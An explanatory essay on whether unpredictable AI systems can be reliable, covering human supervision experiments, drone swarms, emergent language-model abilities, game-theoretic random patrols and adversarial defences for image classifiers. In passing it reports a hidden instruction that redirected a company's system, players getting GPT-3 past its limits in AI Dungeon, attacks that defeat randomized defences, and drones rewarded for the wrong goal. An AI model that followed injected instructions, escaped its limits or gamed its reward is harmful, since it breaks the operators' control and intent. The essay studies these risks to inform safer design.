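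Another team used four versions of GPT-3, an early language model, to tidy up data. They trained a separate program to estimate the chance of success on each item, and rejected items with a chance below 1%. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. Current models are far more capable and may fail on different items, so a user would have to train the program again.

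### Should predictability come before performance?

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that, all else being equal, people should prefer the more predictable system, which few would dispute. It also makes the stronger claim that predictability should come before performance. In the Animal-AI contest, an entry called Sparklemotion was more accurate than one called Juohmaru but much harder to predict, and the paper suggests that comparing both qualities could favour Juohmaru.

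The stronger claim holds only in some situations. System A's passengers know which 62.5 trips out of 100 will succeed, and they stay at home for the rest. An unpredictable system succeeds on 80 trips out of 100 but gives no warning of the 20 failures. If a failed trip merely leaves the passenger where she started, the unpredictable system is better because it provides 80 good trips instead of 62.5. If each failure is a crash that cancels out the value of four good trips, the 20 failures cancel out all 80 successes, and system A is far better.

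Predictability should therefore come first when failures are serious and people are free to refuse the system. A patient with no other treatment left and a ship's crew with missiles already on the way do not have that freedom, and both may do better with a less predictable system that performs better on average.

The paper applies similar reasoning to responsibility, saying that liability arises when someone could have avoided a foreseeable risk by deciding differently. What counts as foreseeable depends on what any diligent method could have revealed, so a designer's surprise is no excuse. A manufacturer that never tested its drones in fog cannot plead that a crash in fog was unpredictable. The defence is stronger when thorough testing would have found no pattern. Critics of unpredictable systems fear this situation most, because a victim may then have nobody to hold responsible.

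### Seeing a failure in time to stop it

Forecasts made before launch don't help an operator who is already watching the system and has to decide whether to take over. Kandul and colleagues tested how well people can judge this with a video game in which a player fires a spaceship's engines to land it between two flags. In June 2022, 119 students each played 30 practice rounds, then watched recordings of 20 landings by an AI system and 20 by a human operator. Each recording stopped after 50% to 75% of the landing, and the student guessed whether the ship would land successfully. Students could earn money for correct guesses.

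The researchers chose the recordings so that the AI system and the human succeeded equally often, on about 60% of landings. Only some students knew whether the AI system or the human was flying.

| Students | Pilot | Correct guesses on successful landings | Correct guesses on failed landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew who was flying | AI | 61.6% | 54.2% |
| Knew who was flying | Human | 69.8% | 65.9% |
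| Did not know | AI | 58.6% | 57.5% |
| Did not know | Human | 65.6% | 66.2% |

Overall, the students' guesses were about nine percentage points more accurate for the human. Knowing who was flying made no significant difference, so prejudice about AI does not explain the gap. Kandul and colleagues attribute the gap to the way the AI system flew. People tend to steady the ship above the landing pad and then descend, while the AI system tended to leave the area between the flags and then slide the ship along the ground to the middle.

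Across successes and failures, the students were right about 58% or 59% of the AI landings. Someone who guessed "success" every time would have been right about 60% of them. The students did not notice that they were worse at judging the AI system, and those who had played the game better were more confident but no more accurate.

Such guesses would be even less useful for a system that rarely fails. Suppose the students who knew who was flying supervised 1,000 AI landings, ten of which were going to fail. At the rates in the table, they would foresee about five of the failures and raise about 380 false alarms. Real supervisors would probably learn to intervene less often, and would then miss more failures.

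This experiment is the best evidence for the view, because it connects acts with outcomes. Although both pilots had the same success rate, the one that flew in an unfamiliar way was harder to judge. But the students were new to the game, and nobody told them after each guess whether they had been right, so they had little chance to learn that a ship sliding in from the side often lands safely. An operator who had seen the results of 200 such landings might judge them as well as a human pilot's, since the AI system's habits were strange but fairly regular.

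An unexpected movement can even help an observer understand what a robot is doing. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion, which an observer expects if she already knows the robot's goal, from "legible" motion, which lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly. Suppose a robot arm reaches for the left of two cups that stand close together. The straight path is predictable, but for most of the way the arm could be heading for either cup. If the arm first swings out to the left, the movement looks odd, but a person across the table can tell sooner which cup she can safely pick up.

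Some systems can also stop themselves. One interviewee in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* worked on autonomous underwater vehicles for energy companies. His engineers extended a vehicle's autonomy without repeating the controlled tests, and in a trial the $5 million machine went off course after the third obstacle until its fail-safe cut in. The fail-safe contained the failure without anyone having to foresee it. This works only where stopping is safe, and a car that stops suddenly on a motorway may cause a crash.

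### How practitioners come to trust a system

The interviewees largely agreed that a trustworthy system consistently does what it should and nothing else. This seems to support people who distrust unpredictable systems. A software architect in defence surveillance, for example, said that a small change in the input should cause only a small change in the output. He thought people would stop using a system that responded to the same request in completely different ways.

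The same architect relaxed this standard when he discussed language models. He could accept varied wording as long as the facts were right, and an agent that gets a task wrong at first if it can try a hundred times and quickly reach a result within an agreed margin of error. In both cases he wanted a reliable result and did not mind how the system got there. He admitted that his customers, who buy systems for armed forces, struggle to define such a margin.

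Airlines have relied on crew-planning software for decades without being able to see how it reaches a solution. Some 10,000 crew members look at the schedules and wonder why they did not get the one they wanted. An interviewee who develops such software thinks that continually measuring the results is what matters. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* notes that this works when feedback comes quickly, but works badly when failures go unnoticed or a single failure is catastrophic. Crew planning suits this approach because a poor schedule annoys people within days and the airline can fix it.

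Other interviewees limited what an unpredictable component could do. The head of a national digital platform treats the language model as untrustworthy and never lets it see citizens' raw personal data, so the model cannot leak that data. An architect in telecommunications wanted separate AI systems to produce the code and the safeguards that check it, for the same reason that programmers should not be the only people to test their own work.

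The study collected 18 people's accounts of how they work and did not measure whether their systems were reliable. The accounts do show that experienced engineers use systems whose individual acts they cannot predict, if they can measure the results or limit the damage. This approach can still be fragile. In an internal test at the defence architect's company, a hidden instruction made the system "talk about puppies instead of ships". Staff could see at once that something was wrong, but the only remedy the architect could offer was a full reset, which erased everything the system had learned.

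## The view that the answer depends on the level assessed

The engineers in those interviews judged a system by its results and accepted not knowing its steps. In his Lieber Institute post, Trusilo argues that people like them and their critics are each right at the level they assess. Critics of the drone swarm object because they cannot foresee or explain what a single drone does. Supporters want to use it because they expect the swarm as a whole to reach its objective more dependably.

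He infers that armed forces cannot simply demand predictability, transparency and reliability, because a system can have more or less of each. Whoever assesses a system has to say which level they are judging and how much of each quality the use requires, given the risk they will accept. The principles he cites do not specify the level. NATO wants AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", which could apply to the drone or to the swarm. An Australian document says the basis of AI decisions should be discoverable in all cases, which seems to apply to every act.

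The two sides also care about different qualities. The critics ask whether people can explain what a single drone does, and the supporters ask whether the swarm is reliable. That leaves open whether each drone is reliable and whether anybody can explain what the swarm does. Two drones might collide over a school while the others continue to the target, and officers reviewing a successful mission might have no idea why the swarm approached from the north. An army would want to know about both individual reliability and the swarm's explainability before buying the system, and Trusilo's resolution does not help with either.

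### Four combinations of parts and wholes

Trusilo's swarm combines unpredictable parts with a result that people can supposedly count on. The other combinations also occur.

| | Predictable whole | Unpredictable whole |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictable parts** | A coin that turns over once a minute | A row of cells that change colour by a simple rule |
| **Unpredictable parts** | The share of heads in 1,000 coin tosses | Possibly, a simulated society of AI agents |

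The turning coin comes from *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI. A coin that starts on heads shows heads again after 100 minutes. An observer can work out the face at minute 37 in the same way, and so can predict every step as well as the result.

Nobody can predict a single coin toss, but 1,000 fair tosses will give between 469 and 531 heads about 95% of the time. A reader raised this case in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the post, to show that a total can be predictable without intelligence. The tosses do have to be independent, because if one hidden magnet made all the coins land the same way, the total would be as uncertain as a single toss.

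The row of cells is a cellular automaton, a grid in which each cell takes its next colour from the present colours of its neighbours. One cell's next colour is easy to work out, but the mathematician Stephen Wolfram claims that for complex programs of this kind, the only way to learn the later pattern is to run the program. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy cites this claim in *Unpredictability of AI*, together with a result by Israeli and Goldenfeld that qualifies it. They found that some of these automata become predictable when the observer describes the pattern in less detail. Whether an automaton's overall pattern is predictable can therefore depend on how much detail the observer needs.

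AI agents can behave like the cells. The company Emergence found its agents harder to predict in mixed groups than alone. Its head, Nitta, told Verdict that societies of agents with identical starting conditions could become "radically different" after days of interaction, so perhaps neither the parts nor the whole is predictable here. However, he attributes the differences partly to the models that the agents used. If every society built on one model ended the same way, an observer who knew the model could predict the ending. To rule this out, the company would have to run the same mix of models many times.

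Since all four combinations seem possible, an army can't infer from the drones' unpredictability whether the swarm's result will be predictable. A predictable result may also be bad. For example, a drone that chose every turn by tossing a coin would almost certainly fail to reach a distant target.

### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

Chance events can average out, but a strong agent's success is predictable because of its skill, as it was for the beginner who expected to lose to a chess program. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines himself as the beginner, playing Garry Kasparov, a former world champion. He can guess a little about Kasparov's moves, such as that Kasparov will not allow an immediate checkmate, but he is far surer that Kasparov will win.

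Yudkowsky then imagines an imitator of Kasparov. For every position, he writes down how likely he thinks Kasparov is to make each legal move, and a computer picks a move at random with those probabilities. His forecasts for the imitator and for Kasparov are therefore the same on every turn. Yet Yudkowsky would easily beat the imitator and easily lose to Kasparov. When Kasparov makes a move that Yudkowsky thought unlikely, there is usually a good reason that Yudkowsky missed, whereas an unlikely move by the imitator is usually a blunder. If Yudkowsky's forecasts give blunders a total probability of 2% per turn, the imitator has a 55% chance of blundering at least once in 40 moves.

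This thought experiment is the best argument for separating the levels. Two players can be equally hard to predict move by move, even when one is nearly certain to win and the other to lose. Operators therefore could not determine whether a drone swarm will succeed by measuring how much an individual drone surprises them.

Yudkowsky can predict that Kasparov will win only if he knows what Kasparov wants and how well he plays. *Belief in Intelligence* gives a more ordinary example: a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict the turns, but he expects to reach the airport. That expectation is reasonable only if the friend wants him to catch his flight, can plan a route and knows the city.

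Some readers thought this was nothing special. One pointed out that a pinball's path is very hard to calculate, yet everybody knows the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another replied that the odds of every bounce are enough to work out where the ball will end up, but that to predict Kasparov's win from the odds of each of his moves, an observer also has to know that he is trying to win.

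A third reader compared the driver to a room thermostat set to 20°C. Nobody can predict when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room, but anyone can predict the temperature. The heating times vary because the thermostat keeps the temperature steady. A timer that ran the heating from six to eight every morning would make the heating times predictable but the temperature unpredictable. This example supports Trusilo better than chess does, because it shows how forcing a system to act predictably can make its results less dependable.

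A swarm that changes course to avoid a storm may work like the thermostat. But people trust a thermostat because they understand how it works and can read the temperature, and they trust Kasparov because of his record against strong opponents. Officers know the objective they gave the swarm, but they may have little evidence of its skill in a real battle.

### Predictable averages and unpredictable abilities

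Early large language models were more predictable in their average performance than in their particular abilities. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) examined how models changed as developers made them larger and trained them on more data. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text on average, fell so smoothly that developers could forecast it, but particular abilities could appear abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. A version with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

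Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to forecast than a single day. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model does, so performance on it can change quickly without moving the average much.

Later researchers disputed how abrupt the changes were. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that the jumps may come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right half the time, and a larger model does so 90% of the time. If only a fully correct answer counts, and errors in the digits are independent, the score rises nearly sixfold, from 12.5% to about 73%, although accuracy on single digits less than doubles.

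Scoring methods do not explain every jump in performance. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, scored models by the probability they gave to the correct answer, a measure that can rise gradually, and still found a tipping point. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the others, performance jumped, fell, fluctuated or showed no trend. They used data from two earlier projects and acknowledge that better methods may make more tasks predictable.

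Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that some of the unpredictability comes from chance in training. They trained small models to add numbers with up to 35 digits, repeating the training hundreds of times with only the random starting point changed, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned the general method and one that had not. As the models grew, a single series of training runs could jump suddenly from failure to success, but the proportion of successful runs mostly rose gradually, apart from an abrupt change at the size where models first became able to learn the method. The two groups remained when the researchers used a gradual score.

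A laboratory that could afford to train a model 500 times could forecast how many of the runs would produce a model that can add long numbers, but one that trains a single very large model gets only one outcome. A customer who needs that skill has to test the finished model, because neither the average loss nor the proportion of successful runs will show whether this particular model has it.

### A search with 100 drones

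Whether less predictable behaviour makes a system more reliable depends on the kind of failure. Suppose 100 drones have to search 20 areas of a forest for a missing hiker, and one working drone is enough for each area. A planner can send a fixed team of five to each area or let every drone pick an area at random. If the drones pick at random, nobody can predict where a particular drone will go.

If nothing breaks, the fixed teams cover every area. If each drone chooses at random, it has a 95% chance of missing a given area, so the chance that all 100 miss it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

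If each drone has a 30% chance of failing, independently of the others, random choice makes the search worse. A fixed team misses its area only if all five drones fail, which has a probability of 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. Under random choice, each drone has a 3.5% chance of both picking a given area and working, so the probability that all 100 miss it is 0.965¹⁰⁰, or about 2.8%.

Choosing areas at random helps if a whole team fails together. Suppose each team shares a charging station and one breaks, grounding five drones. With fixed teams, no drone searches that team's area. If the other 95 drones choose at random, the chance that none of them searches a given area is 0.95⁹⁵, or about 0.8%.

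| What fails | Fixed teams miss a given area | Random choice misses a given area | Fixed teams miss at least one area | Random choice misses at least one area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0.6% | 0% | 11% |
| Each drone independently, with probability 30% | 0.24% | 2.8% | 5% | 45% |
| Five drones that share a charging station | 100% for that team's area, 0% elsewhere | 0.8% | 100% | 14% |

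Randomness helps here only when the drones that fail together are also the ones the planner sent to the same place. It would not help if thick smoke over one area brought down every drone that entered it.

A planner who knows about the charging stations can do better than either arrangement. She can give each area five drones from five different stations and keep those assignments fixed. If a station breaks, five areas lose one drone each, and the four drones left in each area still cover it. Every drone's destination is predictable, and the search misses nothing. Random choice is more useful when she does not know which drones are likely to fail together.

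### Who chooses the level?

Trusilo says that an assessor has to consider the level, but he gives no rule for choosing it. A manufacturer will prefer the level at which its product looks best. In the search with no failures, it could advertise random choice as 99.4% effective, because any one area has a 99.4% chance of being searched. The rescue service might care more about the 11% chance of leaving some part of the forest unsearched.

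The choice of goal raises a similar problem. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky proposes measuring an agent's skill by the share of all possible outcomes that it would have liked at least as much as the one it achieved, with a smaller share indicating greater skill. A commenter in *Seq Rerun Aiming at the Target* objected that this measurement may reflect the target the observer picked more than it reflects the agent. For example, a drone that gets lost and lands in a turnip field looks extremely skilful to someone who decides afterwards that the field was the target.

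Assessors can reduce this problem by choosing the level and the goal before they see the results, and by basing both on a decision that somebody has to make. An officer deciding whether to launch needs to know how the swarm will perform, while a medic who has to walk under the drones needs to know what any one of them might do next. Wood would sometimes look at a level above the swarm, because he thinks what matters is whether a new weapon helps a military unit carry out its missions successfully and responsibly. A reliable swarm could still make a unit less reliable if it took up every radio operator's attention. In some cases the law may fix the level.

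This reply makes Trusilo's view more useful but weaker. If the swarm has to satisfy both the officer and the medic, it has to pass the assessment at both levels, and showing that each side is right at its own level is no longer enough to decide whether to use it.

### Harm to individuals

The swarm's good average does not help the person a drone falls on. People near a machine also need to plan around it. *Predictability is underrated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that surprise is useful against an enemy but points out that predictable behaviour makes planning easier for everyone else. The medic is on the same side as the drones, so surprising her has no military value.

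Supporters can reply that designers could protect her by forbidding drones to descend within 50 metres of a person, while leaving the rest of their routes open. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives a similar case, in which a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board but knows that it won't knock the board over. Such limits work only to the extent that they are enforced. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a video game whose makers adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play. Players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic.

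Random choice can also spread a risk more evenly. When a charging station breaks, a hiker in the affected team's area has no chance of rescue under the fixed plan, while under random choice every hiker has the same 0.8% chance of being in an area the drones miss. But the fixed plan has an advantage if someone notices the breakdown, because the rescue service then knows where to send a helicopter. Under random choice, the service would need the drones to report where they had been.

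### A reliable system with a bad goal

A swarm may also be very good at achieving the wrong goal. Suppose the search drones' designers reward them for the number of hectares they photograph. The drones might do very well by racing over open fields and avoiding the woods, where the hiker is. The swarm would then predictably earn a high reward without helping the hiker.

A good goal does not guarantee safe methods either. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy accepts that people can often predict a system's overall result without knowing the steps. But he worries that there are endless ways to reach any desirable result, most of which he thinks are unsafe. For instance, the friend in Yudkowsky's example might reach the airport on time by driving along the pavement.

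Supporters can answer that predictable machines have bad goals too, and that under NIST's definition a swarm is reliable only if it does what people require. If they require the drones to find the hiker without injuring anybody, a swarm that photographs fields or hits a bystander has failed. This reply is fair, but it depends heavily on people listing their requirements correctly beforehand.

Unpredictable acts also make a wrong goal harder to notice. If the friend secretly meant to drive somewhere else, a passenger who didn't know the city could not tell from the first few turns. She could still watch for airport signs. Similarly, the rescue service could check every ten minutes which parts of the forest the drones had photographed. If they had photographed none of it after an hour, the service could call them back without having predicted where any of them would fly.

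## Does unpredictability protect a system against an opponent?

An intruder, unlike a lost hiker, might study the drones' routes and hide where they are not looking. Mathematicians can prove that acting at random sometimes improves a system's results against an opponent who can learn its habits. Neither Trusilo nor Simpson offers equally firm support for surprising behaviour.

### Guarding one of four gates

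Suppose a night guard can watch only one of a warehouse's four gates, and catches any intruder who comes through it. If he always watches the north gate, or goes round the gates in a fixed order, an intruder who has learned the routine will always enter through an unwatched gate. If he picks a gate at random each night, he stops 25% of intruders, however long they have watched him.

A guard who picks one of four gates at random will meet an intruder 25% of the time, whichever gate the intruder chooses. The guard cannot do better against a clever opponent, because an intruder who also picks at random limits him to 25% whatever he does.

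In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that these two limits always meet when two players each have a finite list of options and one player's gain is the other's loss. His minimax theorem can be written as

max*ₓ* min*ᵧ* *V*(*x*, *y*) = min*ᵧ* max*ₓ* *V*(*x*, *y*)

Here *x* is the guard's mixed strategy (the probabilities with which he picks each gate), *y* is the intruder's, and *V* is the guard's average result. On the left, the guard commits first and the intruder makes the most damaging reply. On the right, the intruder commits first. Since the two sides are equal, the guard loses nothing if the intruder learns his probabilities. Without randomness he would lose a great deal by committing first, because he would stop nobody if he had to announce a fixed gate but everybody if he heard the intruder's choice first.

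### Gates of unequal value

Now suppose there are two gates. An intruder can steal goods worth 4 through one and goods worth 1 through the other. If the guard watches the valuable gate with probability *p* and the other gate otherwise, the average loss from an attack is 4(1 − *p*) at the valuable gate and *p* at the other. An intruder who knows *p* attacks the gate where the average loss is larger, so the guard does best by making the two losses equal, which happens at *p* = 0.8.

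| Guard's rule | Average loss if the intruder picks the gate worth 4 | Average loss if he picks the gate worth 1 | Average loss to an informed intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always watch the gate worth 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Watch each gate half the time | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Watch the gate worth 4 with probability 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Choosing at random with the wrong probabilities can be worse than following a fixed rule. A guard who picks a gate by tossing a fair coin loses twice as much on average as one who always guards the valuable gate. Random choice does better than always guarding that gate only if *p*, the probability of guarding it, is above 0.75.

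The 0.8 is also only an average. A guard who never leaves the valuable gate cannot lose more than 1 in a night, while one who follows the best mixed strategy will sometimes lose 4. If losing 4 would bankrupt the owner, he might prefer the predictable guard. Or he could count that loss as 40, and the same calculation would then put the guard at the valuable gate on about 98% of nights.

The owner can publish the 80% figure and justify it, because any other figure would give an informed intruder a better target. Only the result of each night's draw has to stay secret. As with the tax office's random checks, he can explain the policy even though chance decides each night's choice.

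### Random patrols at Los Angeles airport

Police at Los Angeles International Airport began to use this idea in August 2007. They had too few officers to cover every road and terminal, and had been running one checkpoint a day in a fixed, repeating order. A patient observer could have worked out which roads would have no checkpoint. Milind Tambe, a computer scientist who worked with them, said in Airport Technology's *Game theory at Los Angeles Airport* that the police worried most about a car bomb and the surveillance that might come before it.

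In *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, Pita, Jain and colleagues describe ARMOR, a program they built. Officers enter how many checkpoints they can staff and when. For each road and each kind of attacker, from petty criminals to well-financed terrorists, ARMOR has estimates of what the police and the attacker would gain or lose. These depend on the damage an attacker using that road could do and on the traffic, since officers are more likely to miss a car on a busy road. The program then calculates the checkpoint probabilities that give the police the best average result, assuming that every attacker knows those probabilities and picks the target that is best for him, and uses them to draw a random schedule.

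In one example, the police have two checkpoints for three roads, A, B and C, and C matters much less than the others. A likely solution is to cover A and B together 70% of the time, A and C 15%, and B and C 15%.

The minimax theorem requires one side's gains to equal the other's losses, but an attacker may gain publicity even if the police catch him. ARMOR therefore treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it before choosing. Committing openly can help the leader. In a small game that Pita and colleagues describe, the leader earns 2 if both sides move at once, but 3.5 on average if he commits beforehand to picking each of his two options half the time. The commitment leads the follower to choose a different reply, which is better for the leader.

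Officers can overrule the program, for example after a tip-off about a particular road. The program warns them if they impose a checkpoint it would almost never have chosen, because frequent overrides would undo its calculation. It also makes sense to leave the random selection to software because people are bad at it.

*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010), a review by ARMOR's own developers, gives several kinds of evidence that ARMOR helped. In the mathematical model, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule protected the terminals better than six teams that chose terminals with equal probability. The developers also paid people to try to steal pirates' gold in a game. ARMOR's schedules did better than equal probabilities in every version, whether the players knew nothing about the defence or knew its probabilities exactly. Both schedules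 in these comparisons were random, so the results are better evidence for choosing the right probabilities than for being unpredictable.

The record at the airport is harder to interpret. In January 2009, officers at ARMOR's checkpoints found firearms in seven stops and made five arrests, which Taylor and colleagues call encouraging but "not conclusive". A larger budget had allowed the police to run several checkpoints a day instead of one, and more checkpoints would find more guns even on a fixed timetable. The drivers carrying guns had probably not spent weeks studying the patrols, so these stops are weak evidence that unpredictability works against someone who has. Senior officers said that the airport had become safer, and a group of Israeli security experts judged ARMOR a key part of its defences.

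A proper trial would have to count the attacks that ARMOR deterred, which is impossible because they never happened. Taylor and colleagues say that switching the program off on some days for comparison would be impractical at best and unethical at worst. The mathematical case for random patrols is therefore much stronger than the evidence from the airport.

### Adding noise to an image classifier

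Engineers have also used randomness to defend AI systems themselves. An attacker can often change an image so slightly that nobody would notice, yet make a program label a cat as a lorry. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, describe a defence that works as follows:

1. Engineers train an ordinary classifier on images with random noise added, so that it learns to recognise things through the noise.
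2. When a new image arrives, the system makes many copies and adds different random noise to each. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
3. The classifier labels every copy, and the system gives the most common label as its answer. If no label is clearly ahead, it declines to answer.
4. From the votes, the system calculates how much anyone would have to change the original image before the majority could change.

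That amount is the radius

*R* = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)]

Here *p*_A is a lower limit on the probability that a noisy copy gets the leading label, and *p*_B is an upper limit on the probability of any other label. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If σ is 0.5, *p*_A is 90% and *p*_B is 10%, then *R* is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. For comparison, a change of size 1 could turn one black pixel white, or alter 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each on a scale of 255.

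The method works because an attacker who shifts the image also shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap so much that most of the votes must stay the same. In the example, a change of size 0.3 would leave the leading label with at least 75% of the votes.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The system gave the right label with a radius of at least 0.5 for 49% of the images, and with a radius of at least 3 for 12%. More noise makes larger radii possible but also hides more of the picture, so the share of unaltered images labelled correctly fell from 67% at the lowest noise level to 44% at the highest. Certifying one image took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds, and there was still up to a 0.1% chance that the certified radius was too large.

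Randomised smoothing makes a system's answers more predictable, so it is a poor example of unpredictability making a system reliable. The classifier labels many noisy copies of an input, and the system takes a vote on the labels. Nobody can predict the label of one noisy copy, but the vote cancels out most of the randomness, much as 1,000 coin tosses give a steady share of heads. The method is meant to keep the answer the same when an attacker interferes.

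A stable answer can also be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, imagine a classifier that gives every image the same label, with 75% of the votes each time. Every answer would earn a certificate, although most would be wrong. They add that an image can earn a certificate even after an attacker has altered it, and that users who see the word "guarantee" may neglect other protection. The guarantee also covers only certain kinds of change. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends the method to systems that take pictures and text, but protects only the pictures.

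### Randomness that only seemed to protect

Many other defences have used randomness to keep a system changing, in the hope that an attacker could not find its weak spots. *Faults That Fortify* (2026) lists designs that add randomness to the image, to the network's intermediate calculations or to its learned numbers. These defences often did well in their designers' tests but badly in later ones.

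*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on hiding weak spots from the usual attacks without removing them. Randomness was one of several ways to hide them. Other researchers then used a checklist of five warning signs to detect such defences, but *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) found that a defence could pass the checklist and still be hiding weak spots in this way.

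Randomised defences can still appear stronger than they are. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) re-tested defences that add noise to an image and then clean it up before classifying it. One of them, DiffPure, had a reported accuracy of about 71% under attack. In a stronger test, accuracy was about 43% for the same kind of defence and only 6% for another kind. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76% accuracy for a new randomised defence under one standard attack. It also reports several further checks, on the grounds that tests that ignore the randomness can overestimate such defences. Because stronger tests have lowered earlier figures, this one needs confirmation from people who did not build the system.

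*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) tested whether randomness itself was helping by making versions of three defences that used the same noise every time. With randomised smoothing, the fixed and random versions were equally robust once the system voted over about five noisy copies of the input, so the protection came from the vote rather than from the noise being unpredictable.

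DiffPure was a less clear case. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed pattern, so variety seemed to help. But a version that rotated through three fixed patterns did as well as fresh noise, even though an attacker could learn three patterns. Du and colleagues' results also suggest that the original figure may have been too high.

Lucas and colleagues found that randomness can even help an attacker who can keep trying. Suppose a random defence labels an altered image correctly 95% of the time. An attacker who submits that image 20 times has about a 64% chance of at least one success, because the chance that every attempt fails is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With fixed noise, the system gives the same answer every time, so if the first attempt fails, the rest will too.

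This explains much of the difference between the airport and the classifier. If the intruder at the four gates could run away unharmed whenever he met the guard, he would have a 94% chance of getting in within two attempts. Random patrols help because a failed attempt can put him in prison, whereas an attacker who sends images to a website may lose only a fraction of a second when an attempt fails.

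Randomness can still make attacks harder for someone who sees only a system's outputs. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes randomly altering the scores that such an attacker uses to improve an image step by step. Attackers can counter this by repeating each query and averaging the results. In a test on 2,000 images, this method succeeded almost 80% of the time against one older defence and about 70% of the time against two others. The new defence reduced the success rate by at least about 45%, according to its developers, but some attacks still succeeded.

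Engineers have also made progress on protection without noise. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes networks whose outputs cannot change by more than their inputs do, so the guarantee is certain rather than statistical. On ImageNet, the largest network gave correct answers with a guaranteed radius of 1 for 22.4% of images, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network of this kind. Smoothing still has an advantage for larger changes, since Cohen and colleagues used it to reach 37% at that radius in 2019, on a sample of 500 images. The *LipNeXt* results were still improving as the networks got bigger.

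### Opponents who do not adapt

The guard's mixed strategy protects him only from an intruder who would otherwise exploit his habits, and it can increase his losses against one who wouldn't. For example, if an intruder who knows nothing tosses a coin to choose between the gates worth 4 and 1, a guard who always watches the valuable gate loses 0.5 on average, while one who follows the mixed strategy loses 0.8.

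The weather cannot learn either. Suppose a river floods the north gate on 70% of wet nights and the south gate on the other 30%, and the owner has one flood barrier. If he always puts it at the north gate, it will be in the right place on 70% of those nights. If he chooses at random, with the same probabilities as the floods, it will be in the right place on only 58% of them (0.7² + 0.3²). Random choice helped in the drone search only because the planner did not know what was likely to fail.

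Trusilo's swarm does face an opponent who can adapt, but the gate examples support using it less than they seem to, because they involve a short list of known options and a calculation of how often to use each one. Nobody has made that calculation for drones that improvise, or checked that improvising works better than a fixed plan. An army could apply the theory more directly by preparing six attack plans that it knows are safe and choosing one at random before each mission.

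### Confusing one's own side

Choosing in advance would also let the army tell its own side the plan. At the airport, officers receive the schedule before their shift, so the randomness hides the patrols only from outsiders. Dog handlers still disliked an early version that planned their patrols in great detail, and preferred a looser schedule that let them respond to events. A drone swarm that improvises after losing communications has no schedule to share beforehand. Engineers could load the same secret list of random numbers into every drone, so that the drones could predict one another's moves but the enemy could not. However, an enemy who captured one drone might be able to read the list.

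Randomness also makes a system harder to test. Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding it where possible, partly because a tester can systematically search small variations of an image for mistakes if the system always gives the same answer to the same input. With a random system, an operator who reports a fault may be unable to reproduce it, and a repair may appear to work only by chance. The defence in *Faults That Fortify* avoids this difficulty by using random hardware faults only during training, so the network in use always gives the same answer to the same image.

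Bystanders need to plan around a machine as much as the medic under the drones does, but they have even less warning because nobody gives them a schedule or a list of secret numbers. The designers of a security robot can randomize only its route, so that burglars cannot tell where it will be at midnight. The robot can still drive at walking pace and stop for pedestrians in the same way on every route, each night.

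## Is a group of varied agents more reliable than its members?

A warehouse owner who does not trust a single security robot could buy five and act on what most of them report. Engineers do something similar when they run several AI agents on the same problem and combine the results. They hope that agents which behave differently will make different mistakes, so that the group is right more often than its members. Whether this works depends on how they combine the results and how often the agents are wrong at the same time.

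Suppose five runs of a program each answer a yes-or-no question correctly with probability 0.8, independently. A majority vote is right if at least three runs are right. The chances of exactly three, four and five correct answers are about 20%, 41% and 33%, so the vote is right about 94% of the time. If each run is right with probability 0.4, the vote is right only about 32% of the time, which is worse than a single run.

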